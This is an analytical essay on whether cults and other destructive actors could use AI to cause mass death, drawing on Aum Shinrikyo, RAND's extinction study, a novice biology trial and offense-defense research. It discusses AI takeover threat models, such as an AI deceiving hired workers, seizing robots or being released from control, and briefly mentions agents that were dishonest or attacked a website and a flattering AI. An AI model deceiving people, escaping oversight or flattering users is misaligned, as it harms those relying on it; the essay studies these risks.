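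Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside call ChaosGPT a warning, and say that it could not make long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread. They mention it alongside the release of GPT-4 a month earlier, but according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, it ran on the older GPT-3.5. Either way, it was a weak system that tried to follow its instructions, so we can learn little from it about releasing a strong system that does not try to follow them. Its maker may not have wanted anyone dead, since immortality is an odd goal to give a machine meant to end the world, and the videos suggest a wish for an audience. The episode does show how quickly somebody will give a new tool the worst available goal, even if only out of curiosity.

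More people might release an AI than would plan a massacre. Pistono and Yampolskiy's list of those who might create a malevolent AI on purpose includes doomsday cults, people who want a place in the history books and depressed people seeking "suicide by AI". Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside add people who have lost their livelihoods to automation and people who are attached to a chatbot and want it to be free. They also quote prominent figures in the field who welcome machine successors, such as Rich Sutton. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber wrote that humans "will not remain the crown of creation" and that this was acceptable. Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly called it "speciesist" to insist on human control. Such views could lead someone to release a system, or an insider to leak its weights.

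### Whether it would do what the destroyer hoped

A released system with aims of its own would share the destroyer's aim only by coincidence. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's reasoning suggests that it would try to take control, but it might leave people alive afterwards. It would have a good reason to protect people, at least at first, if it needed them to run power stations and make chips. Its aims might also be so limited that it did nothing dramatic.

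Bengio gives an example with a much worse result. Someone asks an AI to solve climate change, and it designs a virus that kills much of the population, because people are the main obstacle and the instructions were not clear about what counted as harm. The person who asked did not want this, though a destroyer would. The same system, asked to kill everyone, might misunderstand that instruction just as badly.

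Uncertainty about what the system would do should deter some destructive actors. Aum Shinrikyo and the Chicago group RISE expected a chosen few to survive, but an uncontrolled superintelligence might kill those few too. A negative utilitarian wants suffering to end, but a system with unknown aims might keep people alive in misery or create new minds that suffer. Releasing such a system would suit someone who hated the present world and did not care what replaced it, or someone who wanted machines to inherit the Earth. Most other motives for causing mass death require some control over the outcome.

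Even so, the possibility of release raises the estimated danger. In the chain of five conditions, the chance that a system does what a destroyer asks was 1 in 10. Suppose there is also a 3 in 10 chance that the system has aims of its own, and a 1 in 3 chance that releasing such a system would serve the destroyer's purpose. The combined chance is then 2 in 10, and if nothing else changes, the risk of a catastrophe over thirty years from 1,000 actors rises from 26 to 45 per cent. These figures are invented too, and the other conditions probably would change, since an AI acting for itself might not need the destroyer to carry out the physical work.

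Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would put the chance of disaster from such a system far higher. On the book's website, in *Isn’t the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, they say that AI brings wealth and power until it crosses some critical threshold, "at which point it kills everyone". Nobody knows where the threshold is. They compare AI companies to firms that make more profit the further they enrich uranium, which will ignite the atmosphere at some unknown level of enrichment.

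Yudkowsky and Soares's view implies, though they do not say so there, that the builder's intentions hardly matter. A cult that built a superintelligence to kill everyone and a company that built one to cure cancer would get the same result. This makes destructive actors less important, because a company or government would almost certainly build a superintelligence first, and it would kill everyone before a cult could build one. Deliberate release adds most to the danger if Yudkowsky and Soares are partly right, so that a superintelligence would be deadly once free but people can contain it for a time. The longer they contain it and the more organisations hold such a system, the more chances somebody has to release one.

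## From intention to mass death: Aum Shinrikyo and what AI changes

A person with a capable and obedient AI still needs premises, equipment, materials, practical skill and time to turn its answers into deaths. The best test so far of how hard this is comes from Aum Shinrikyo, a sect that wanted to bring about the end of the world and had much more money and scientific training than most violent groups. On 20 March 1995, its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 1999) reports that thirteen people died and more than 5,500 were injured. This fell far short of the sect's aim, and a month later a truck bomb that two men had prepared killed 168 people in Oklahoma City.

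### A sect with money and scientists

Aum began in the 1980s as a yoga school run by Shoko Asahara, who mixed Buddhist and Hindu teachings with Christian prophecy. Kallenborn and Ackerman write in an article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative that he came to believe his followers had to start the apocalypse themselves and that he would emerge as a new Christ. They add that the sect hoped to set off a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Asahara also taught that killing people could save them from bad karma, so his followers could see murder as a kindness.

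By 1995 the sect had roughly 10,000 followers in Japan and more in Russia. Full-time members gave it everything they owned, and it also ran businesses, so it could pay for land, buildings and laboratories without help from a government. Its recruits included graduates in chemistry, physics and medicine. The Japanese police were reluctant to investigate a registered religion. Aum sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a machine for causing earthquakes.

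Much of what outsiders know about this work comes from Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, and his team interviewed important members of the sect, some of them on death row. NTI's article about the report, *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, points out that earlier writers had paid far more attention to the chemical attacks and the sect's strangeness than to its failed biological programme.

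Aum's biological programme matters more than its chemical one to anyone worried about human extinction, because a disease can spread from person to person and a gas cannot. Danzig and colleagues judged the biological programme a failure, and as far as anyone knows, its attacks killed nobody. They thought the chemical programme had been more capable than the Tokyo attack suggested.

### Why it killed so few

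Asahara gave his weapons projects to trusted followers, whose obedience made it easy for him to start expensive projects and keep funding them. But Danzig and colleagues found that the sect's strict hierarchy also distorted the work and the members' judgement of how well it was going. People who depend on a leader's favour and think he has supernatural insight are slow to tell him that his idea has failed.

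Secrecy made mistakes harder to correct. Aum had thousands of followers but could tell only a few what it was planning, so a small group did most of the work. The leaders persuaded, isolated or killed members who objected. This protected the plan but removed people who might have asked useful questions. Accidents repeatedly endangered the members who worked on the weapons, but Aum did not give up.

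The police also held Aum back. They were remarkably slow to act against the sect, but even the expectation of a raid disrupted its weapons work. Aum prepared the Tokyo attack in a hurry because its leaders expected the police to search their buildings soon and hoped to distract them. Its earlier sarin attack, in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, also had a practical purpose. It targeted judges who were hearing a property case against the sect, and eventually killed eight people.

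So an apocalyptic group carried out its two deadliest attacks mainly to avoid trouble with the law. Sceptics can reasonably say that grand plans give way to self-protection when the people behind them have an organisation to protect. But this also makes the Tokyo death toll a poor measure of what Aum could have done if it had waited and prepared properly. Danzig and colleagues warned against taking comfort from the sect's many failures, because the attacks that killed people came after a series of failed attempts. A group that keeps trying, as Aum did despite its bizarre beliefs and wasted money, may need to succeed only once.

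NTI calls Aum a key data point because there are so few cases to study, which is also a reason not to rely on it too heavily. After 1995, several prominent American politicians and scholars predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. No such attack has happened in thirty years, but that only rules out a fairly high risk. If the risk had been 10 per cent a year, the chance of thirty years without an attack would have been about 4 per cent. If it had been 1 per cent a year, the chance would have been 74 per cent. We therefore can't tell from the record whether the risk is negligible or merely low, and nearly all of that record comes from before anyone could ask a capable AI for help.

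### Knowing and doing

Aum struggled partly because its members lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. A beginner can read in a recipe that dough should be kneaded until it is ready, but will not know when to stop without having felt dough at that stage. An experienced baker may be unable to describe that feel, or may not realise that it needs explaining.

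Laboratory work depends heavily on this kind of skill. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said when he presented his report, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He thought trained people could rely more on written instructions in chemistry. This fits Aum's record, since its chemists killed people but its biologists did not, even though they also had scientific training and access to the published literature.

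Tacit knowledge matters less as tools improve. Kallenborn and Ackerman call this "deskilling" and point to an international competition in which school pupils and undergraduates engineer organisms. The winning entries reach a level that only experienced staff in advanced laboratories could manage several years earlier. They also report that experts disagree about how far this will go. Some think the danger is exaggerated because biology involves many interactions that nobody understands well, while others think somebody will almost certainly misuse the techniques as they spread.

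An AI might supply some of the missing skill. Unlike a manual, it can answer a question about what has just gone wrong, suggest several explanations and propose a way to tell them apart. But it usually has only the user's description to work from, and a beginner may leave out a detail that an expert in the room would have noticed. AI models already do better than human experts on some written tests of laboratory problem-solving, but those tests don't show whether a beginner would know what to ask or could follow the advice.

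### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Those without AI could still use the internet. The tasks came from dual-use biology, which is valuable in medicine but could also help someone make a weapon. Earlier trials of hands-on laboratory work had involved ten people or fewer, or had lasted only a short time. Hong and colleagues registered their plan for analysing the results before they knew which participants had used AI, so they could not choose a method that favoured one answer.

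The main measure was how many people completed all the core tasks. With AI, 5.2 per cent did, and without it, 6.6 per cent. If the groups were about equal in size, that is four people against five. The result is good evidence that AI models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but much weaker evidence that they made no difference, because so few people in either group finished. Even if AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6 per cent, a trial of this size would have had only about a 30 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

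A later analysis combined results from the separate tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the range of uncertainty included no benefit. An improvement of that size, if real, could still matter in a long project. If five tasks each had a 30 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing all five would be about 0.24 per cent. Raising each to 42 per cent would raise that chance to 1.3 per cent, more than five times as much. The trial's main result shows no sign of so large an effect, but four people against five is too little to rule it out.

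The trial is only partly reassuring, because about one novice in seventeen finished the tasks, with or without AI. If a thousand determined people tried, dozens might get that far. They would still be a long way from causing mass death, since the tasks were only part of what a weapon would require. The participants also worked openly in a laboratory equipped for them, whereas a secret group would have to set up its own. But most participants presumably cared less about succeeding than a fanatic would.

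The trial's greatest limitation is its date, because AI models have improved a lot since mid-2025 and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with the models of 2026. Developers' assessments are more worrying. Anthropic sets thresholds for how much a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and applies stricter safeguards to models that reach them. In September 2026 it concluded that its technology had reached one of these thresholds but not a higher one.

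The two kinds of evidence are compatible. The trial measured what ordinary beginners achieved in practical work. A developer's threshold is a judgement about what a model could contribute, usually based on written tests, expert opinion and small experiments. A model could be very useful to someone with some training without enabling a person who has never worked in a laboratory to succeed. If so, the models of 2026 would have helped Aum's scientists more than they would help a lone misanthrope. Developers also have mixed incentives, since a warning can make their product look powerful but also brings expensive precautions. Their findings are a good reason to expect more help from newer models than Hong and colleagues measured, but they cannot show how much more.

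### Killing many and killing everyone

Aum killed thirteen people in Tokyo. Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation is about 1.2 billion deaths, nearly a hundred million times as many. Extinction looks much harder still if one counts survivors. Killing all eight billion people would take less than seven times as many deaths as Bostrom's threshold, but an attack that only reached the threshold would leave 6.8 billion people alive.

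Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that advises governments, asked whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They expected people to be too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for AI to wipe out. They then tried to disprove the hypothesis by examining nuclear war, disease and climate change.

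They concluded that nuclear war would be an almost unimaginable disaster but would probably leave survivors, who might rebuild the population. Even if an AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries possess, there would be too few to target everyone or irradiate all the usable farmland. The fires would also produce less smoke than the amount of ash produced by the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

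Extinction by disease was plausible but very difficult to bring about. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually restore the species. To leave fewer than 4,000 survivors, an attacker would have to kill 99.99995 per cent. The main obstacle is that communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, and someone would have to reach them all.

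Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone either, even if an AI accelerated it, because people could move towards the poles. Vermeer's team thought that much more potent greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. But that would take a few hundred million tonnes of them, and international monitors would have to miss the factories making them. A large state might conceivably manage this, but a cult hiding in rented buildings could not.

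The team also listed four things an AI would have to do to succeed: adopt extinction as its goal, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep operating after human society had collapsed. They thought that missing any one of them would make it fail.

A destructive actor would make the first condition much easier to meet by giving the AI the goal. The actor would also help willingly, so the AI would have at least one person it did not need to deceive. But the actor would contribute far less to the other two conditions, because a small sect does not control factories or missile forces, and its members would be as vulnerable to the collapse of society as anyone else.

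Vermeer did not rule out extinction. He thought it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to, but said that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident. *Extinction of the Human Species*, a review of the academic literature, describes the uncertainty in any such judgement as deep. A particular weakness of RAND's approach is that three people looking for a way to kill everyone may miss one that a superintelligence would find, especially if it involved a technology that nobody has thought of yet.

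### Getting states to do the killing

A group that cannot build a weapon capable of ending civilisation might try to exploit the weapons governments already have. Kallenborn and Ackerman think that even terrorists who stole or built a nuclear weapon could not get enough of them to threaten humanity's survival. Such terrorists would hope instead to start a war between states that have thousands. Asahara's plan for an American–Soviet war was a version of this.

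On the technical route that Kallenborn and Ackerman describe, attackers would break into the systems that control nuclear weapons or make a government believe that missiles were on their way. On the political route, they would carry out an attack and make it look like the work of a rival state. AI could help with either by finding weaknesses in software or forging convincing evidence. Kallenborn and Ackerman think a country that let AI launch its weapons without human approval would be easier to deceive.

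Such a plot would be difficult because the attackers would depend on other people's decisions. Leaders might wait for more evidence, doubt what they saw or telephone their opponents. Kallenborn and Ackerman think the plot would probably succeed only when relations between nuclear powers were already very tense, so the attackers would have to wait for a crisis and act before it passed. A superintelligence might improve their odds by helping them understand politics and psychology better. But no amount of intelligence could guarantee how a government would react, because that depends partly on chance.

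If RAND is right about nuclear war, a provoked exchange would not kill everyone, but it could easily pass Bostrom's threshold for devastation. It would have suited Asahara, who expected to rule the survivors, better than it would suit a negative utilitarian who wanted nobody left to suffer.

Some ways of raising the risk of extinction need even less skill. Kallenborn and Ackerman use the term "existential spoiler" for an attack on efforts to prevent a catastrophe from some other cause. If an asteroid large enough to end civilisation were about to hit the Earth, someone who sabotaged the only mission to deflect it could kill billions without making any weapon of mass destruction. Such an attack is possible only if an asteroid like that is approaching. Astronomers found one of roughly the right size in 2022, but do not expect it to cross the Earth's orbit for centuries. Similarly, an attacker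 could cause a disaster by removing the safeguards from a superintelligence somebody else had built, but only if such a system existed and the safeguards were all that prevented the disaster.

An attack can also raise the risk even if no one intends it to. Kallenborn and Ackerman give the example of a government that responds to terrorism by using a superintelligence to hunt down the group responsible, and hastily removes limits on the system.

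In general, the less skill a plan needs, the more it depends on luck. A direct attack on all of humanity needs extraordinary ability but no particular political crisis. A group with modest abilities might be able to provoke a war or sabotage a rescue mission, but only at the right moment. Kallenborn and Ackerman therefore concluded in 2023 that terrorists were extremely unlikely to cause an existential disaster in the near to medium term, but added that AI might lower the barriers considerably.

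### Whether intelligence is what they lack

Sotos (2021) argues in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* that people worry too much about superintelligence and too little about the things it might control. He distinguishes the "central system", which makes decisions, from the "peripheral systems" through which it affects the world, such as weapons, laboratories, machines and speech. A superintelligence without any peripheral systems could not hurt anyone. Catastrophes also don't require intelligence, since an asteroid can cause one.

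Sotos gives Stalin as his human example. Stalin's government killed about a million people in the Soviet Union in 1937 and 1938. He was not superintelligent, but he controlled a vast security apparatus. Sotos writes that Stalin could not have done this with the same brain in Switzerland. Sotos also notes that snakes, which are far less intelligent than people, bite about five million people a year and kill a hundred thousand of them.

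He then tries to calculate how much one superintelligence would add to the danger. Suppose 3,000 molecular biologists know how to end civilisation, and each has a one in a million chance a year of doing so. The median survival time of civilisation would be 231 years. Adding a superintelligence with the same yearly chance would reduce the median by 28 days. It would make less difference if more people could already end civilisation. With 30,000 such biologists, the median would be 23 years, and adding the superintelligence would reduce it by less than seven hours.

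This result depends on treating a superintelligence as one more person. Sotos also considers a far more murderous superintelligence, with a 5 per cent chance a year of ending civilisation, and says its arrival would be equivalent to giving 50,000 more people the ability to do so. He does not calculate the effect in his example with 3,000 biologists, where it would reduce the median survival time from 231 years to about 13. He replies that tens of thousands of dangerous people are a more immediate and more likely problem than software that tries to kill us. That may be right, but it is a claim about probability and does not show that superintelligence is unimportant.

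The more serious problem is that destructive actors could use a superintelligence as a tool. If it gave ten times as many people the ability to end civilisation, Sotos's formula would cut the median survival time from 231 years to 23. Sotos himself expects "savants", programs that far outperform people in only one or a few fields, to spread dangerous abilities in biology before any superintelligence exists. His paper is therefore little reassurance about cults with AI, since it suggests they might not need a superintelligence to gain such abilities.

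His point about physical systems is still a good one. A perfect plan may require objects that don't exist yet, and making them takes time even if designing them takes a second. During that time, people might discover the plan or remove something it needs. The same applies to a sect with the world's best adviser but no laboratory.

### What no intelligence can do

A superintelligence would also face limits that do not depend on who owns it. RAND's Edward Geist and his colleague Moon proposed a preliminary framework for identifying them in *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025). Vermeer and Heitzenrater build on earlier RAND work of this kind in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, which names limits in computation, information and the manipulation of the physical world.

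The computational limits arise because, as some problems get bigger, the number of possible answers grows much faster than computing power can. A travelling salesman who wants the shortest round trip through ten cities has 181,440 routes to choose from. With twenty cities there are about 61,000 trillion. For many problems of this kind, nobody knows a method that always finds the perfect answer quickly, and most computer scientists think there isn't one. But computers often find very good routes, and a salesman doesn't need the perfect one, just as someone planning a murder doesn't need a perfect plan. These limits would protect us only where a good approximate answer was useless, as when someone tries to guess a long password.

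Missing information is a different kind of limit, because reasoning can't recover facts that the evidence doesn't contain. Vermeer and Heitzenrater give the example of a message encrypted with a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. Every possible message of that length is equally consistent with the encrypted text, so even a superintelligence could not work out the right one without the key. In biology, many facts have never been measured. A superintelligence might guess them better than any scientist could, but it would have to test many of its guesses, which takes equipment and time.

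The physical limits are the most familiar. Materials have to be obtained, machines need energy, and living things take time to grow. A superintelligence could choose the best use of the available resources, but they would still be limited.

These arguments refute the idea that a superintelligence could do anything, but they are much weaker evidence that it could not help someone kill a great many people. Human beings already have the physical means to do that, and nothing in physics or mathematics requires those means to be expensive. The essay *The Power of Intelligence* notes that it would be suspicious to assume that human ability is already close to the maximum. Nobody has shown that the limits on a superintelligence lie safely below what a destructive actor would need.

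### Planning, patience and hired hands

People who take the danger more seriously reply that a sufficiently capable system could obtain the physical means it lacked. It could earn money, order equipment and hire people to do small parts of the work without telling them its overall purpose. Aum had to find scientists who would join a sect and keep its secrets, whereas a group with a superintelligence might need very few believers and a larger number of employees who thought they worked for a normal company.

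Each employee would also be a risk. Vermeer and Heitzenrater expect that an AI could not be sure of persuading people, and that each attempt would increase the chance of discovery. A supplier might ask questions, or a technician might recognise what she is making. The system would probably be better than Asahara at inventing explanations, but it would have to deceive everyone until the work was finished.

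A destructive actor who used robots would face fewer questions than one who relied on human staff. In a paper on combining robotics with advanced AI, RAND warns that millions of robots could one day be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries", though it expects the benefits of robots to outweigh their risks in most settings. With that many robots, there would be much less need for people with hands-on skill, and tacit knowledge would protect us less if one machine could learn it and copy it to others. A destructive actor would still have to own the robots or take control of other people's. At present, few laboratories could run for long without human staff.

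Patience would be another advantage. A comment on *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a LessWrong reply to Vermeer's team, argues that killing everyone would be easy for an AI that had already taken control of humanity, because it could order some people to kill others, as governments have done in past genocides, and would have billions of years to finish. This is a good answer to the claim that survivors would hide on remote islands. But an AI would have to win control before it could be so patient, and a cult leader who wanted to see the end himself could not wait billions of years. The argument applies best to a system that someone had released to act on its own, or one that kept pursuing its owner's goal after the owner had died.

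AI would help a group like Aum with some problems more than others. It could have given the sect's biologists much better advice and reduced the number the sect needed. It could have checked reports of success against the actual results, as long as Asahara wanted the truth and the AI was honest, which OpenAI's agents often were not. Its advice might have led him to abandon the earthquake machine, although a system trained to please its user might have helped him design one. It would have helped less with neighbours' complaints, families who wanted their children back and the court cases that led the sect to attack judges. Aum made its worst mistakes while it feared the police, and a group with better advice would still have had reason to fear them.

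## Whether defenders with better AI can hold off attackers

A destructive actor with a capable system and a workable plan must still get past defenders, who will also have AI. The main reason to expect the defenders to win is that large companies and governments will usually have each new ability first, and can use that lead to fix the weaknesses an attacker would look for. How much this helps depends on how long the lead lasts and whether the weaknesses can be fixed at all.

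### Why the leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain the lead with a simple model. A developer spends an amount of money i on computing. One function, f_h, converts the money into computing operations, and another, f_a, converts the operations into the performance p of the finished system:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

A given level of AI performance gets cheaper over time because chips and algorithms both improve. The computing power that a dollar buys from AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. The computing power needed to recognise images with a given accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022 because of better algorithms. If both trends held for AI in general, the cost of a given performance would fall by a factor of about 3.6 a year. A system that costs $100 million to train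 today would cost $100,000 in about five and a half years.

These improvements have an access effect and a performance effect. The access effect is that more people can afford any given level of performance. The performance effect is that everyone, including those who already had the best system, gets a better one for the same money. Pilz and colleagues took both terms from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which applied them to the amount of data a system needs.

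Suppose a dangerous ability appears once an AI system passes a certain level of performance, which at first nobody can afford. As costs fall, the company with the largest budget reaches that level first, then a smaller company, and eventually an individual with a modest budget. By then the largest company's newest system is far beyond that level, so the individual faces defenders who have known about the ability for years and have better systems. The lead can also grow, because the largest companies keep spending more. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023.

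A large company's lead shrinks when extra performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so a company that spends heavily on a better one gains almost nothing, and everyone else catches up. Pilz and colleagues think large companies could still defend themselves at that point by running many more copies of their models. They also note that some dangerous abilities may first appear in specialised systems that need little computing. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth as much computing as GPT-3, so a small group might not be behind at all in such a narrow field.

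The basic model also assumes that people can use only systems they have trained themselves. With published or stolen weights, attackers don't have to wait until they can train a comparable system, so defenders may have months to prepare instead of the years they have in the model.

### What a few months would buy

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, also builds her case in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* on the "adaptation buffer", the delay before an ability in the best models becomes generally available. She accepts that terrorists will try to use AI for terrible attacks and that a single success could kill millions of people. But she objects to the hope of keeping dangerous abilities away from them indefinitely, and she reads Hendrycks and colleagues' plan as resting on that hope.

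She compares that hope with a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear bomb keeps falling. At first, governments would only have to watch large stocks of uranium and the plants that enrich it. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on AI would similarly have to become more intrusive each year while achieving less. She thinks governments should instead treat the end of the delay as a deadline for preparing.

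Suppose open-weight models lag private ones by six months in cyber skills, which is within AISI's July 2026 estimate, and a private model turns out to be able to break into a type of hospital equipment. If its developer takes a month to notice, five months remain before open-weight models can do the same. If engineers can then write a fix in one month and hospitals can install it in three, they will finish with a month to spare. But a hospital whose machines are too old to fix and take 18 months to replace will be exposed for 13 months.

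Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of open models with the dangerous ability, and researchers can lengthen it by getting better at predicting abilities before they arrive. In the example, a further six months' delay would cut the old hospital's exposure from 13 months to seven, and also forecasting the ability six months earlier would cut it to one. Toner thought the buffer had already begun for AI that could help beginners make known pathogens, because OpenAI had warned that its models were close to being able to do this.

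Toner points out that the buffer can also vanish, because somebody might discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Defenders would then get no warning. She does not "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic upheaval and machines that might escape human control. People expect roughly that situation if a superintelligence arrives soon, so her strategy is more convincing for the next few AI abilities than for a superintelligence.

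### Software and disease

Time to prepare helps defenders more in some fields than in others. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) examine how the offence-defence balance, the relative ease of attacking and defending, changes when both sides put in more effort. This matters for AI because better AI is in many ways like more effort, as it lets one person do the work of hundreds.

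One of their models concerns flaws in software. An attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has not found it first. Suppose a program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, with each side's discoveries random and unrelated to the other's. As long as neither A nor D exceeds N, the expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows is:

A × (N − D) / N

With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, this gives:

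| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders both search harder for flaws, attackers benefit at first, because two people who each find a few flaws will rarely find the same ones. Defenders benefit later, once they have found all the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe see the same pattern in a ground invasion. An army that can guard only half a border leaves a gap for the enemy to march through, and doubling the army's size closes it. The two researchers doubt that the pattern holds for missile defence.

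The model gives some support to the hope that AI will eventually make software safer, and Garfinkel and Dafoe found that defenders do better in it if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws. But it assumes that nobody adds new flaws, which programmers do constantly, and that a flaw stops being dangerous when the defender discovers it. In practice, the flaw stays dangerous until somebody installs the repair. A company can send an update to a billion phones in days, but power stations and small hospitals may run old software for years.

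Disease is harder to defend against because protecting people takes longer than updating software. A vaccine needs testing, manufacture and distribution while the disease spreads. Regulators approved the first Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and by then the virus had reached nearly every country. Better AI might design a vaccine within hours, but clinical trials and manufacturing would still take time. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not easily find cures for harmful agents designed with a weaker one.

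An adaptation buffer also helps less against a new disease, because defenders cannot make a vaccine for one that does not exist yet. They have to use the time for measures that work against many diseases, such as stocks of protective equipment, better monitoring for outbreaks and broad antiviral drugs. These are closer to Garfinkel and Dafoe's fully guarded border, since they do not depend on guessing where the attack will come. They are also expensive, and governments must pay for them before anyone has seen the threat.

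A destructive actor can choose where to attack, so the balance between attack and defense in the most vulnerable field matters more than the average across all fields. If AI made every computer secure but did nothing for public health, a person who wanted mass death would have lost little, because disease was always a more promising method than cyberattacks.

### The case for resilience

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest argument that societies can cope without restricting access to AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that AI is a powerful but ordinary technology, like electricity or the internet, and that the main defences against misuse should lie outside the AI system. Whether a task is harmful often depends on facts the system does not have. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive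 email has no information about whether the email will be used for marketing or phishing, but filters that catch fraudulent email work whoever wrote it. For biology, Narayanan and Kapoor would similarly concentrate defences on the point where a person tries to buy materials.

They add that limits on AI can harm defenders. If a model refuses to look for flaws in software, the engineers who maintain a power grid can't use it to find theirs, while a determined attacker can train a model that doesn't refuse. Defenders with good tools have some natural advantages, such as full access to their own systems.

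*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, adds a historical argument. Early computer worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds brought down leading websites. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, and testing their software automatically. Governments did not restrict access to computers. For years, some of the testing tools have been far better than any human at finding certain flaws, and anyone can download them. Kapoor and Narayanan say defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, though they admit the transition was painful.

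They think the gap between the best models and publicly available ones is "at most a few months", so restrictions can delay access by only a few months. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to license models, ban open weights and perhaps restrict the movement of researchers. Protection would then depend on those controls alone, and a discovery that made training much cheaper could suddenly defeat them. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, though they are less hostile to controls. They expect limits on the spread of AI to become less practical as the number of developers grows, and want governments to also work on reducing the harm each ability does once people have it.

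In a Breakthrough Journal essay of November 2026, two writers question the expectation of catastrophe. They claim no special knowledge of AI, but have spent much of their careers disputing environmentalists' predictions that technology would bring ruin. In their experience, new risks and their remedies are less novel than people admit. They point out that OpenAI's agents often attacked Hugging Face with methods that human hackers had used for decades. They also question RAND's reasoning about extinction, asking why an AI that could secretly take over enough factories to overheat the planet could not also make more nuclear warheads.

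But the essay mostly argues against the fear of machines with their own aims. Its writers accept that criminals, non-state actors and governments could do terrible damage with AI, and they complain that talk of rogue machines has distracted people from this. They would presumably worry more about a well-equipped cult than about a rogue machine.

Sceptics are right that most of these defences would be worth having even if no destructive actor ever obtained an advanced AI. Detecting an outbreak early helps a country whether the disease came from a cult, an accident or an animal. Resilience also does not require identifying the attacker in advance, which is a great advantage against people who plan alone and in secret.

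The argument is weaker on speed. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will change the economy slowly because organisations take years to adopt new tools. They acknowledge that an attacker does not have to wait for this, but the delay does apply to defenders. A hospital needs a budget, a supplier and trained staff before better AI makes it any safer, while a lone attacker can start the day a model appears. The slow adoption that reassures Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs therefore also slows defence. They also admit that the American government is poor at the patient, cooperative work that resilience requires.

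Narayanan and Kapoor's advice also depends on AI remaining a normal technology. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this, and in particular disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the two views call for conflicting policies. Encouraging open-source AI spreads defensive tools and prevents a few companies from holding all the power, but it could also release a superintelligence that nobody controls.

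### One success

Cybersecurity improved because people survived the attacks and learned from them. A bank, for example, can tolerate defences that fail against one attack in a thousand. Somebody who aims at mass death may need to succeed only once, and the survivors might be unable to apply the lesson. If defences stop 99.9 per cent of such attacks, the chance that at least one of a thousand independent attempts gets through is about 63 per cent, and a civilisation may not be able to withstand that failure rate.

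In the chain of five conditions set out earlier, much better defences would cut the thirty-year risk posed by a thousand actors from 26 per cent to well below 1 per cent. If the actors found a field in which defence is hopeless, the risk would rise to about 95 per cent. These are still invented numbers, but they illustrate why people who agree about everything except defence can disagree about the danger.

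An attack is usually a series of steps, and defenders may need to interrupt only one, which weakens the claim that an attacker needs only one success. For example, a supplier who refuses an order can stop a plot that everyone else has failed to stop. If the attacker wants to kill every human being, defenders have the advantage, because the attacker has to succeed everywhere. The claim is therefore much stronger for an attack that kills millions or billions than for one that causes extinction.

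### Watching everyone

If a technology made mass killing easy and used only common materials, neither guarding the materials nor threatening attackers would work. Bostrom thinks the general solution would then be preventive policing, the ability to stop almost anyone who begins to prepare such an attack. States would have to watch people closely enough to notice the preparations.

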